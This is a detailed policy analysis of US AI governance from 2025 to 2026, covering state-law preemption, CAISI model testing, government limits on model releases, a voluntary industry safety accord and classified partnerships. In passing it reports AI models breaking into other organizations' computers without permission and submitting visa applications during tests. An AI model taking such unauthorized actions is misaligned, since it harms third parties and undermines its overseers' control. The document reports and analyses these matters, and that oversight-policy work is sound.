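Republicans in Congress first tried to give the labs more than OpenAI had requested, without asking for any testing in return. An early version of Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", a tax and spending package, included a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI. According to IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025), the ban would have applied to states that wanted federal money for AI infrastructure. Advocates for states' rights and children's online safety fought the proposal, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* recounts. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and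 Trump signed the rest of the package three days later.

After such a lopsided vote, the White House could hardly promise the labs a statute soon. The AI Action Plan, which followed on 23 July, relied on money instead. It recommended that Washington keep AI-related funds away from states with "burdensome AI regulations", yet not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It did not define these terms. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, interprets this as a plan to use federal funds to put pressure on states, with agencies considering a state's AI rules when they make funding decisions. A state can still keep its AI law if it is willing to give up the grant.

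OpenAI did get something close to the federal "front door" it had asked for. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The labs kept cooperating with it after the Senate vote, even though they hadn't gotten preemption of state laws. If they had seen testing as something to trade for preemption, they could have withheld it. Perhaps they valued the testing for the federal expertise that came with it. They may also have hoped that cooperating would help them get preemption later.

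Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress for relief from state AI laws, after five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant ones. California's frontier safety law followed in September. New York enacted one in December, and Illinois had one by the middle of 2026. OpenAI had complained about bills in March, but the labs now faced statutes aimed at their most capable models.

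Trump's December order was the administration's most ambitious response. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so Trump told several agencies to use their existing powers.

- The attorney general was to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money.
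- Other agencies were to consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
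- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress. It had to leave alone state laws on child safety, on the state's own use of AI and, for the most part, on data centers.

The order does not require labs to test models or share information. The administration had adopted the industry's request but dropped the voluntary cooperation OpenAI had offered in return. Lehane had also focused on frontier model security, whereas the only example the order names is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force models to give false results. The order's provisions on disclosure are closer to the labs' concerns, because frontier safety laws rely heavily on requiring developers to publish and report information.

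The order's legal force is doubtful. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FTC's commissioners voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a draft of the agency's statement, which had been due in March. Under the draft, federal law would override a statute like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law at all.

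xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removes many safety and testing requirements. Legislators had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may not fully explain the change. Still, the outcome suggests that federal pressure can change a state law without a valid claim to override it. xAI also sought relief in court, where it didn't need to offer the federal government anything in return.

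### Congress asks for more in return

Trump's advisers were supposed to draft a bill, but on 20 March 2026 the White House released a set of recommendations instead. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes them as nonbinding and notes their warning against open-ended liability. The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", which the law firm Alston & Bird reports included laws regulating AI development. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had published a rival draft on 18 March that treated developers' liability differently, so Republicans had not yet agreed on what should replace the state laws.

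OpenAI had offered voluntary tests in return for protection from state laws with no end date, but House members then proposed much stricter terms. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that they would be audited twice a year. In exchange, they would get three years of relief from state laws on AI development.

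The draft came two days after news of an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The administration was thus again getting the kind of cooperation OpenAI had offered in exchange for relief from state AI laws, without a statute preempting those laws. The labs had little left to offer Congress except acceptance of binding rules.

House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum, and pointed out that state legislators had often acted when Congress stalled. ARI had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much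 as it preempts".

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause twice in the following months.

| Version | State laws that would give way | State laws that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | For three years, laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois | Laws on the use or deployment of models |
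| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports | Generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and state purchasing rules |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal act | Laws more protective than the federal act |

The July version is fairly close in scope to OpenAI's original request, since both concentrate on the companies that build the most capable models. It would also partly grant one of Lehane's smaller requests, which was strong protection for information that companies shared voluntarily. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, notes that the bill would exempt assessment reports given to the regulator from public records requests. However, those reports would come from a system of federal oversight rather than from voluntary sharing.

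Trahan's revision came on 19 November, after Democrats won the House. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no preemption statute, and the three states' frontier safety laws remained in place. The administration's position rested on an executive order, a list of recommendations and an unfinished FTC statement.

Trahan calls the new approach "floor preemption". It would give the labs very little of the uniformity they had asked for, because a lab that sells its models nationwide would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state rules. Someone, probably a judge, would also have to decide which laws count as "more protective". That could be hard when, for example, a state requires fewer audits than the federal act but makes developers publish more of the results.

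## Government testing and oversight of new models

When a lab lets officials test a model before release, the government learns what the model can do and gains time to prepare for it. Until mid-2026, testing gave the government no say over the release. That June, the Commerce Department effectively banned two new Anthropic models, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit its latest model to customers whom officials had approved. In September, the labs promised President Trump that outside auditors would check their safety controls, although the labs would hire the auditors themselves.

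### What officials see when they test a model

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced its first agreements with labs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks with the companies, and planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what the parties intend to do but doesn't let either force the other to do it.

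The institute existed because of Biden's AI order, so its future was uncertain once Trump revoked the order. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute and to have NIST work with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Homeland Security departments on a full set of national security tests. It also asked for a federal team that understood both AI and national security, and for classified computers on which the government could run thorough tests. A realistic test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may contain secrets about how the weapon works, so neither a lab's ordinary staff nor an ordinary data center can handle it.

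Anthropic wanted the government to test foreign models too. It had tested R1, a free Chinese model from DeepSeek, and found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat, but it wanted officials to be able to check the next such model quickly. It described the purpose of testing as finding "national security uses and misuses", so the same tests would also show officials how they could use a model.

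Eight days later the labs' industry body made a milder version of the request. Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that the government has knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats that nobody else has. It asked for voluntary programs in which federal experts would evaluate models before and after release, and for closer coordination with the British institute. The labs were asking the government to keep testing them, so it is hard to count testing as a concession.

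The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, and complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American and foreign systems and look for back doors in the foreign ones. In a role closer to trade negotiation than safety inspection, it would help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

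The AI Action Plan endorsed CAISI's testing a few weeks later. Anthropic welcomed this and asked for continued investment in the center, but wished the plan had done more about transparency. Anthropic wanted developers to report publicly on their safety tests and to meet basic standards that outsiders could verify, but neither the plan nor the new center required this.

CAISI's access grew anyway. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the companies had still not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies could take part. Lutnick had originally put CAISI in charge of unclassified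 evaluations only, but the agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, which met at least part of Anthropic's request.

Developers often give CAISI access to versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. The public version of a model normally refuses to help write malware or grow a pathogen, so testing it mostly measures how well the refusals work. Testing without safeguards shows what the model can do, and so what someone who stole the weights might be able to do with it. Customers never get this version, and a lab would be reckless to share it widely.

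CAISI has little power to act on what it learns. The May announcement gave the number of evaluations but no results, and mentioned no power to delay a release or make a company fix a flaw. NIST described the improvements from testing as "voluntary". If CAISI found a model dangerous, it would have to persuade the company to act or alert another part of the government with stronger powers.

### From voluntary review to control over releases

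In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Because hackers could also use it, Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's warnings about the model alarmed officials. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, later blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying he had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". The episode suggests that a lab can prompt government control by being candid about a danger, which gives other labs a reason to say less.

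Trump planned to sign an order on the most capable models on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it more widely. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the final order allowed 30. Calling the president is a standard lobbying method, and neither account mentions the companies offering anything in return for the shorter period.

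Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process that would work as follows.

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
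2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get the model early, so that they can use it to protect things like power grids and banks.

The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained that the government could look at models early but not block them, and that a developer could release a model before the 30 days were over. It also predicted that taking part would help a company sell to hospitals, banks and federal agencies. If so, refusing would cost a lab money even though no law required it to join.

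The process is much like the one OpenAI proposed in March 2025. Participation is voluntary, the tests are classified, and the government has to protect the companies' secrets. But the order provides no relief from state laws, and it put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge instead of OpenAI's choice, the Commerce Department. Commerce has only an advisory role, which BGR notes was missing from the May draft. The NSA also has its own interest in the models because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a month of exclusive access to a model that finds unknown software flaws would help with both.

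About ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models completely because it couldn't easily check the nationality of users all over the world. The June order gave the government no power to impose such a ban, so the directive must have rested on another authority. Export control law seems the most likely, since the Commerce Department administers it and can use it without a new act of Congress.

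On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI announced it would restrict its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed but objected publicly to making this kind of process "the long-term default", and said it expected to release the model more broadly within weeks.

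Under the June order, OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models, and the Anthropic directive had made a ban a credible threat. A few weeks with a limited set of customers would have been far less damaging than a ban. This fits the bargaining model. The order had described choosing early customers as a joint task, but in OpenAI's case officials had the final say.

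By July the arrangement seemed to apply more widely. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration now decided which organizations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a lab may not formally need permission but still be unwilling to release a model that officials oppose.

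According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), technology companies had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and the new vetting left some of them wishing for regulation like President Biden's. Some people in the industry had lobbied against Biden's rules, but his reporting rule had not let officials choose a lab's customers.

The written process clarified little. The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. However, Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, found that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start to use them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open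 Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the public still did not know which models it covered.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing test questions would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. But the government could publish the general rules while keeping the tests secret. A lab that doesn't know how officials treated its competitors cannot tell whether its own treatment is fair. It also has little chance of challenging that treatment in court, because the order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

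Conner also asked whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with other governments. In late September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) had relayed a report that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies gave new models to foreign partners. In 2024 the American institute had planned to work closely with the British one on its feedback to labs. The labs' industry body had asked for more of this cooperation in 2025, so the government's involvement here went directly against the labs' request.

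### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026 the labs had given the public new reasons to worry. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' computers without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were due on 3 November.

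On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a short agreement with six companies. Its title uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's new official term for AI, which Trump ordered agencies to adopt the same day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

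The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are supposed to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
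3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies have long used similar layers. The accord applies them to the company's procedures more than to any particular model. None of the four layers includes a government agency, so the accord neither adds to CAISI's access nor replaces the secret framework.

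The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", which means a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty under the accord itself.

Some of these provisions resemble requests that the labs made in 2025, but usually with an important difference.

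| Provision of the accord | Closest request from 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Anthropic wanted basic safety standards that the public could verify | Each company sets its own standards |
| Internal checking team | No close match | A new commitment |
| Outside auditor | Frontier Model Forum wanted voluntary evaluations by government experts | The company hires the auditor |
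| Board committee | No close match | A new commitment |
| Regular meetings on standards | OpenAI proposed coordinating standards for safeguards with officials | The companies meet to set the standards |
| Possible future laws | OpenAI and Google wanted preemption, while Anthropic wanted a single national transparency standard | The government promised neither |

The labs thus took on several commitments they had not proposed, and did not get the preemption or the protection from lawsuits that some of them had wanted. This looks like a poor trade for the labs, unless they were also trying to avoid something. The public was alarmed, an election was five weeks away, and the government had shown in June that it could take a model off the market. The labs may have been heading off a stricter law, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Trump seemed to see the accord similarly, saying that "it really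 is a form of protection", although he did not explain whom it would protect.

The accord also required little new work from the labs. Anthropic noted in July 2025 that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks, so the labs had probably already built much of the accord's first layer. They also stood to benefit from good relations with the president. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Ordinary lobbying would therefore explain the signatures about as well as bargaining would.

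### Deadlines and the two verdicts on the accord

Trump announced a task force on 4 October to lead the administration's work on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC were to head it. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told labs to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning was strong given that the task force's main agreement with the labs is voluntary.

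The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science and technology advisers. One of the study's three subjects is how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. Sacks, who reportedly helped delay the June order, was co-leading the council in June, so labs that want light oversight have at least one sympathetic member there.

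The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and announced some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

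The order of these steps is awkward. The auditors start a month before the companies need to have any standards to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, when there will be little to review. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim to" hold the board meeting.

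Sacks said on the day of the signing that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Writing for Axios, Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Both sides accept that the companies will do the policing, and Trump himself praised their "tremendous self-policing". They disagree about whether the companies will do it well when no official is checking.

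Sacks's view has some merit. Six companies, several of them direct competitors, have publicly accepted the same duties. The duties have dates attached, so anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. If one has not, its competitors, employees and investors will probably notice. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can also act against businesses that deceive their customers. It might look into a company that advertised an audit it never held, though that would fall far short of enforcing the accord itself.

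For now, Basu's description is more accurate. Each company writes the standards, hires the auditors who check whether it meets them, and appoints the directors who read the results. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but unlike the AI auditors, they work to standards set by outsiders and under laws that punish fraud. The accord would be much stronger if the auditors published their findings, or at least sent them to CAISI, which has tested many of the models and could tell whether an audit was serious.

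### Proposals in Congress to block dangerous models

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three such proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. CAISI does not have the power to block models, and Trump expressly declined to create a licensing requirement in his June order.

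Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three in that it would set no binding federal safety standards. Officials could stop a dangerous model, but the act would not define in advance what makes a model safe. The July version already covered outside audits and incident reports, two things that the labs have now promised or been told to do voluntarily. The main difference is that a regulator would receive the results under the bill.

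The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Conner thought the administration had created such a licensing system informally. OpenAI objected to the informal version in June. A statutory version would last longer, but it might suit the labs better, because a regulator usually has to publish its rules and give reasons for a refusal, and a company can challenge the decision in court. Under the secret framework, a lab has to guess what officials want, without knowing whether they want the same from other labs.

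The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would reach furthest into the companies by placing government evaluators inside them. It could also lead to limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models do unintended things that harm other people, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. OpenAI and Google had asked for less liability in 2025, and the draft would give them more.

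Whether officials should be able to block a model depends largely on how good their tests are. The Frontier Model Forum described the science of AI safety in 2025 as "still nascent", with many open questions about how to test advanced models. A poor test does limited damage if its result is only advice. But if the result determines whether a model can be released, a false alarm can delay the model for much of its useful life, and a missed danger means the government approves a dangerous model. Officials also have reason to be too cautious, since people will blame them more readily for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed.

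The argument for a blocking power is that officials stopped models in 2026 even without one. They used a directive and a request, under criteria that outsiders could not examine, while CAISI had the test results but no power to act on them. A statute could at least give one body both the evidence and the decision. The SAFE AI Act would not do this quickly, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

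## Classified partnerships: clearances, threat intelligence and custom models

In March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the government for more access to its classified work, including faster security clearances and warnings about foreign spies. OpenAI also wanted the government to pay for models for intelligence and nuclear weapons work. Such arrangements give a lab customers and information it could not get any other way, but they also let officials vet its staff, directors and investors.

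### How a company gets into classified work

To see a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, a signed promise to keep its contents secret for life, and a job that requires seeing it. Investigators check an applicant's finances, foreign relatives and past conduct. With rare exceptions, the government gives clearances only to US citizens, which rules out many of the labs' researchers.

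The company needs its own permission, called a facility clearance. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and explain why it needs access to classified information for a particular job. The company's senior executive and security officers must then get personal clearances. Officials also look for "foreign ownership, control or influence" (FOCI). The company must report any foreign investor with 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, along with foreign directors, lenders and large sources of foreign income.

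If a foreign stake worries officials, they can demand changes in how the company is run. The mildest is a board resolution that excludes a minority investor from classified matters. The strictest is a proxy agreement, in which a foreign owner gives nearly all its voting rights to American citizens with clearances. These rules matter to the labs because the Japanese investment group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money from state funds in the Gulf.

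Classified data may go only onto computers that officials have inspected and accredited for that level of secrecy, usually on networks with no internet connection. Ordinary customers send questions to servers that the lab controls and never handle the model's weights. Classified users can't send their data to those servers, so a copy of the weights has to go onto the government's own machines or into an accredited commercial cloud. The lab then has less control than it has with other customers, because it usually cannot monitor how people use the model and needs people with security clearances to update or remove it.

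A lab can avoid much of this by working through companies that already have the clearances. Anthropic's model Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure platforms and cloud that hosted it (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems in February 2026. Slow clearances evidently did not keep Anthropic out, although it reached its customer through intermediaries.

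### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Lehane complained that a facility clearance can take a year or longer, which is longer than most models stay at the frontier. He asked for a faster process for labs "committed to supporting national security". He also suggested that a facility clearance and FOCI approval could count toward quicker permission to sell ordinary cloud software to agencies, so that a lab could use one round of vetting in both markets. Anthropic asked for faster clearances for individual "industry professionals" to help them work with the intelligence agencies.

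The main requests offered each side something and would have made each depend on the other in different ways.

| Request | Who asked | What the lab gains | What the state gains | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster clearances | Both | Classified contracts of its own, without a go-between | Engineers it can tell what it actually needs | The lab needs officials' continuing approval of its staff and owners |
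| Classified threat intelligence | Both | Warnings about spies and hackers | Reports on how foreign users misuse models | The lab relies on officials to identify attackers, and officials rely on the lab to see what its users do |
| Funded custom models | OpenAI | Payment for work that has no commercial buyers | Models that understand its secret data | The state needs the lab to build the next version, and the lab can't sell the result elsewhere |
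| Security standards in federal contracts | Anthropic | An advantage over less secure competitors | Better protection against theft without a new law | The lab builds to specifications that officials can tighten |
| An industry consortium | OpenAI | A joint voice in asking for things like computing power | One place to reach the whole industry | The state loses some ability to play labs off against each other |

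Lehane's most ambitious proposal was for the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks such as secret nuclear work and interpreting satellite images. He expected agencies to need the model weights on their own premises and a lot of computing power. He asked the government to commit money early so that companies could order chips and electrical transformers and start construction. That would have made the state an early backer of new data centers as well as a software customer.

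If the government held a model's weights, it could keep running the model after falling out with the lab. But models go out of date quickly, so a lab gives up less than it seems to when it hands over the weights.

Anthropic focused on model theft. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Anthropic argued that stealing a single frontier model would give China what those chips are used to produce, even without the chips. It proposed classified and unclassified channels through which the labs and the intelligence agencies would share reports of attempted break-ins and of foreign groups misusing models. The channels would be modeled on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies in one industry, such as banking or electricity, pool reports of attacks and receive government warnings. Anthropic also wanted the agencies to make tracking foreign AI development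 a top priority and to do it with the labs and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

One of Anthropic's smaller requests could have considerably reduced its independence. It asked that the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence study what security "may become appropriate" to keep control of highly agentic models, which act on their own for long periods. A study would not commit anyone to anything, but Anthropic was inviting the intelligence agencies to consider how tightly its products should be guarded. Less than a year earlier, Aschenbrenner had argued that no private company could protect its weights from China on its own. A company interested only in sales would have had little reason to make this request.

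OpenAI's Economic Blueprint proposed a consortium in which AI companies would work out good practices for dealing with the national security agencies, decide which requests to put to the government first, and bring AI into secret work in ways "consistent with US and company policies". This condition might have mattered a great deal, because a united industry could have insisted on common limits to military use. But competitors who jointly set their terms of sale can break antitrust law, and each has a reason to make its own deal. On 1 May 2026, after falling out with Anthropic over such limits, the Pentagon signed up seven other companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

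### Models for nuclear laboratories and the military

OpenAI had agreed to its best-known classified arrangement before it sent the March requests. On 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office, it announced that it and Microsoft would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new administration. Only researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share Venado, so the deal covered fewer people than the roughly 15,000 scientists OpenAI said the national laboratories host.

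Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network during 2025 and announced on 28 August that OpenAI's o3 model was running on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers would use the model to study how plutonium ages, which affects whether old warheads still work, and to develop safeguards against biological threats. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called this the first national security use of OpenAI's reasoning models on a government machine of this kind. OpenAI had released a better model, GPT-5, three weeks earlier, so even this favored project was using an older model than the one available to the public.

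Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-graphics chips and was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. That is plenty to run a finished model, but the AI labs' largest clusters already had more than 100,000 chips, so the weapons laboratories could not have used Venado to train a serious competitor. The state gained a useful tool but little ability to do without OpenAI.

Los Alamos is also under mixed control. The federal government owns it, and a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages it. If Congress ever adopted Schneier's proposal to turn failing AI companies into national laboratories, they might be run similarly, with a contractor's employees working on problems that officials choose.

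In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security agencies. These models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. This was a fairly modest adaptation. Until 2026, according to The Decoder, models could read classified data but not learn from it. Reading a document leaves a model's weights unchanged, while training on classified documents changes them, so the model becomes as secret as the documents.

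In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. A copy of a lab's model would go into an accredited data center with classified data such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Defense Department would still own the data, and company staff with clearances might see it in rare cases, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Officials first wanted to see how well the models performed with unclassified data.

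Lehane had asked for almost exactly this a year earlier. Keeping title to the data doesn't settle who owns the trained model. The model combines the lab's weights with the state's secrets, so the lab can't take it back to its own offices, and the government can't give it to a competing lab without exposing the first lab's technology. If they quarrel, neither can make full use of the model.

The policy researcher Aalok Mehta also warned, in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, that secrets could reach people inside the department who aren't cleared to see them. A filing system can keep an officer from opening a report meant for someone else, but a model trained on that report may repeat part of it to anyone who asks the right question. Separate models for separate groups of users would reduce the danger, though they would cost more and give the labs more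 work.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the department had begun early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. The tuning need not have involved secrets and might have meant little more than fewer refusals, which the Pentagon had requested from OpenAI, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

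The labs got only some of the speed they wanted. The Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). If unclassified approval takes months, a lab can expect classified approval to stay slow unless an agency badly wants its product.

A company would do most of this to win a large customer. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026, while the labs were working out secret safety measures with the White House, technology companies were also pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. OpenAI also went ahead at Los Alamos without waiting for faster clearances or funding, so if it regarded that work as something to trade, it did its part before receiving either in return.

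### Intelligence for the labs

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included several of the labs' security requests. It recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect themselves from hackers and disloyal employees. It also called for Homeland Security to set up an information sharing center for AI, and for agencies to tell companies about AI vulnerabilities they discovered. Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on security coordination and said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own.

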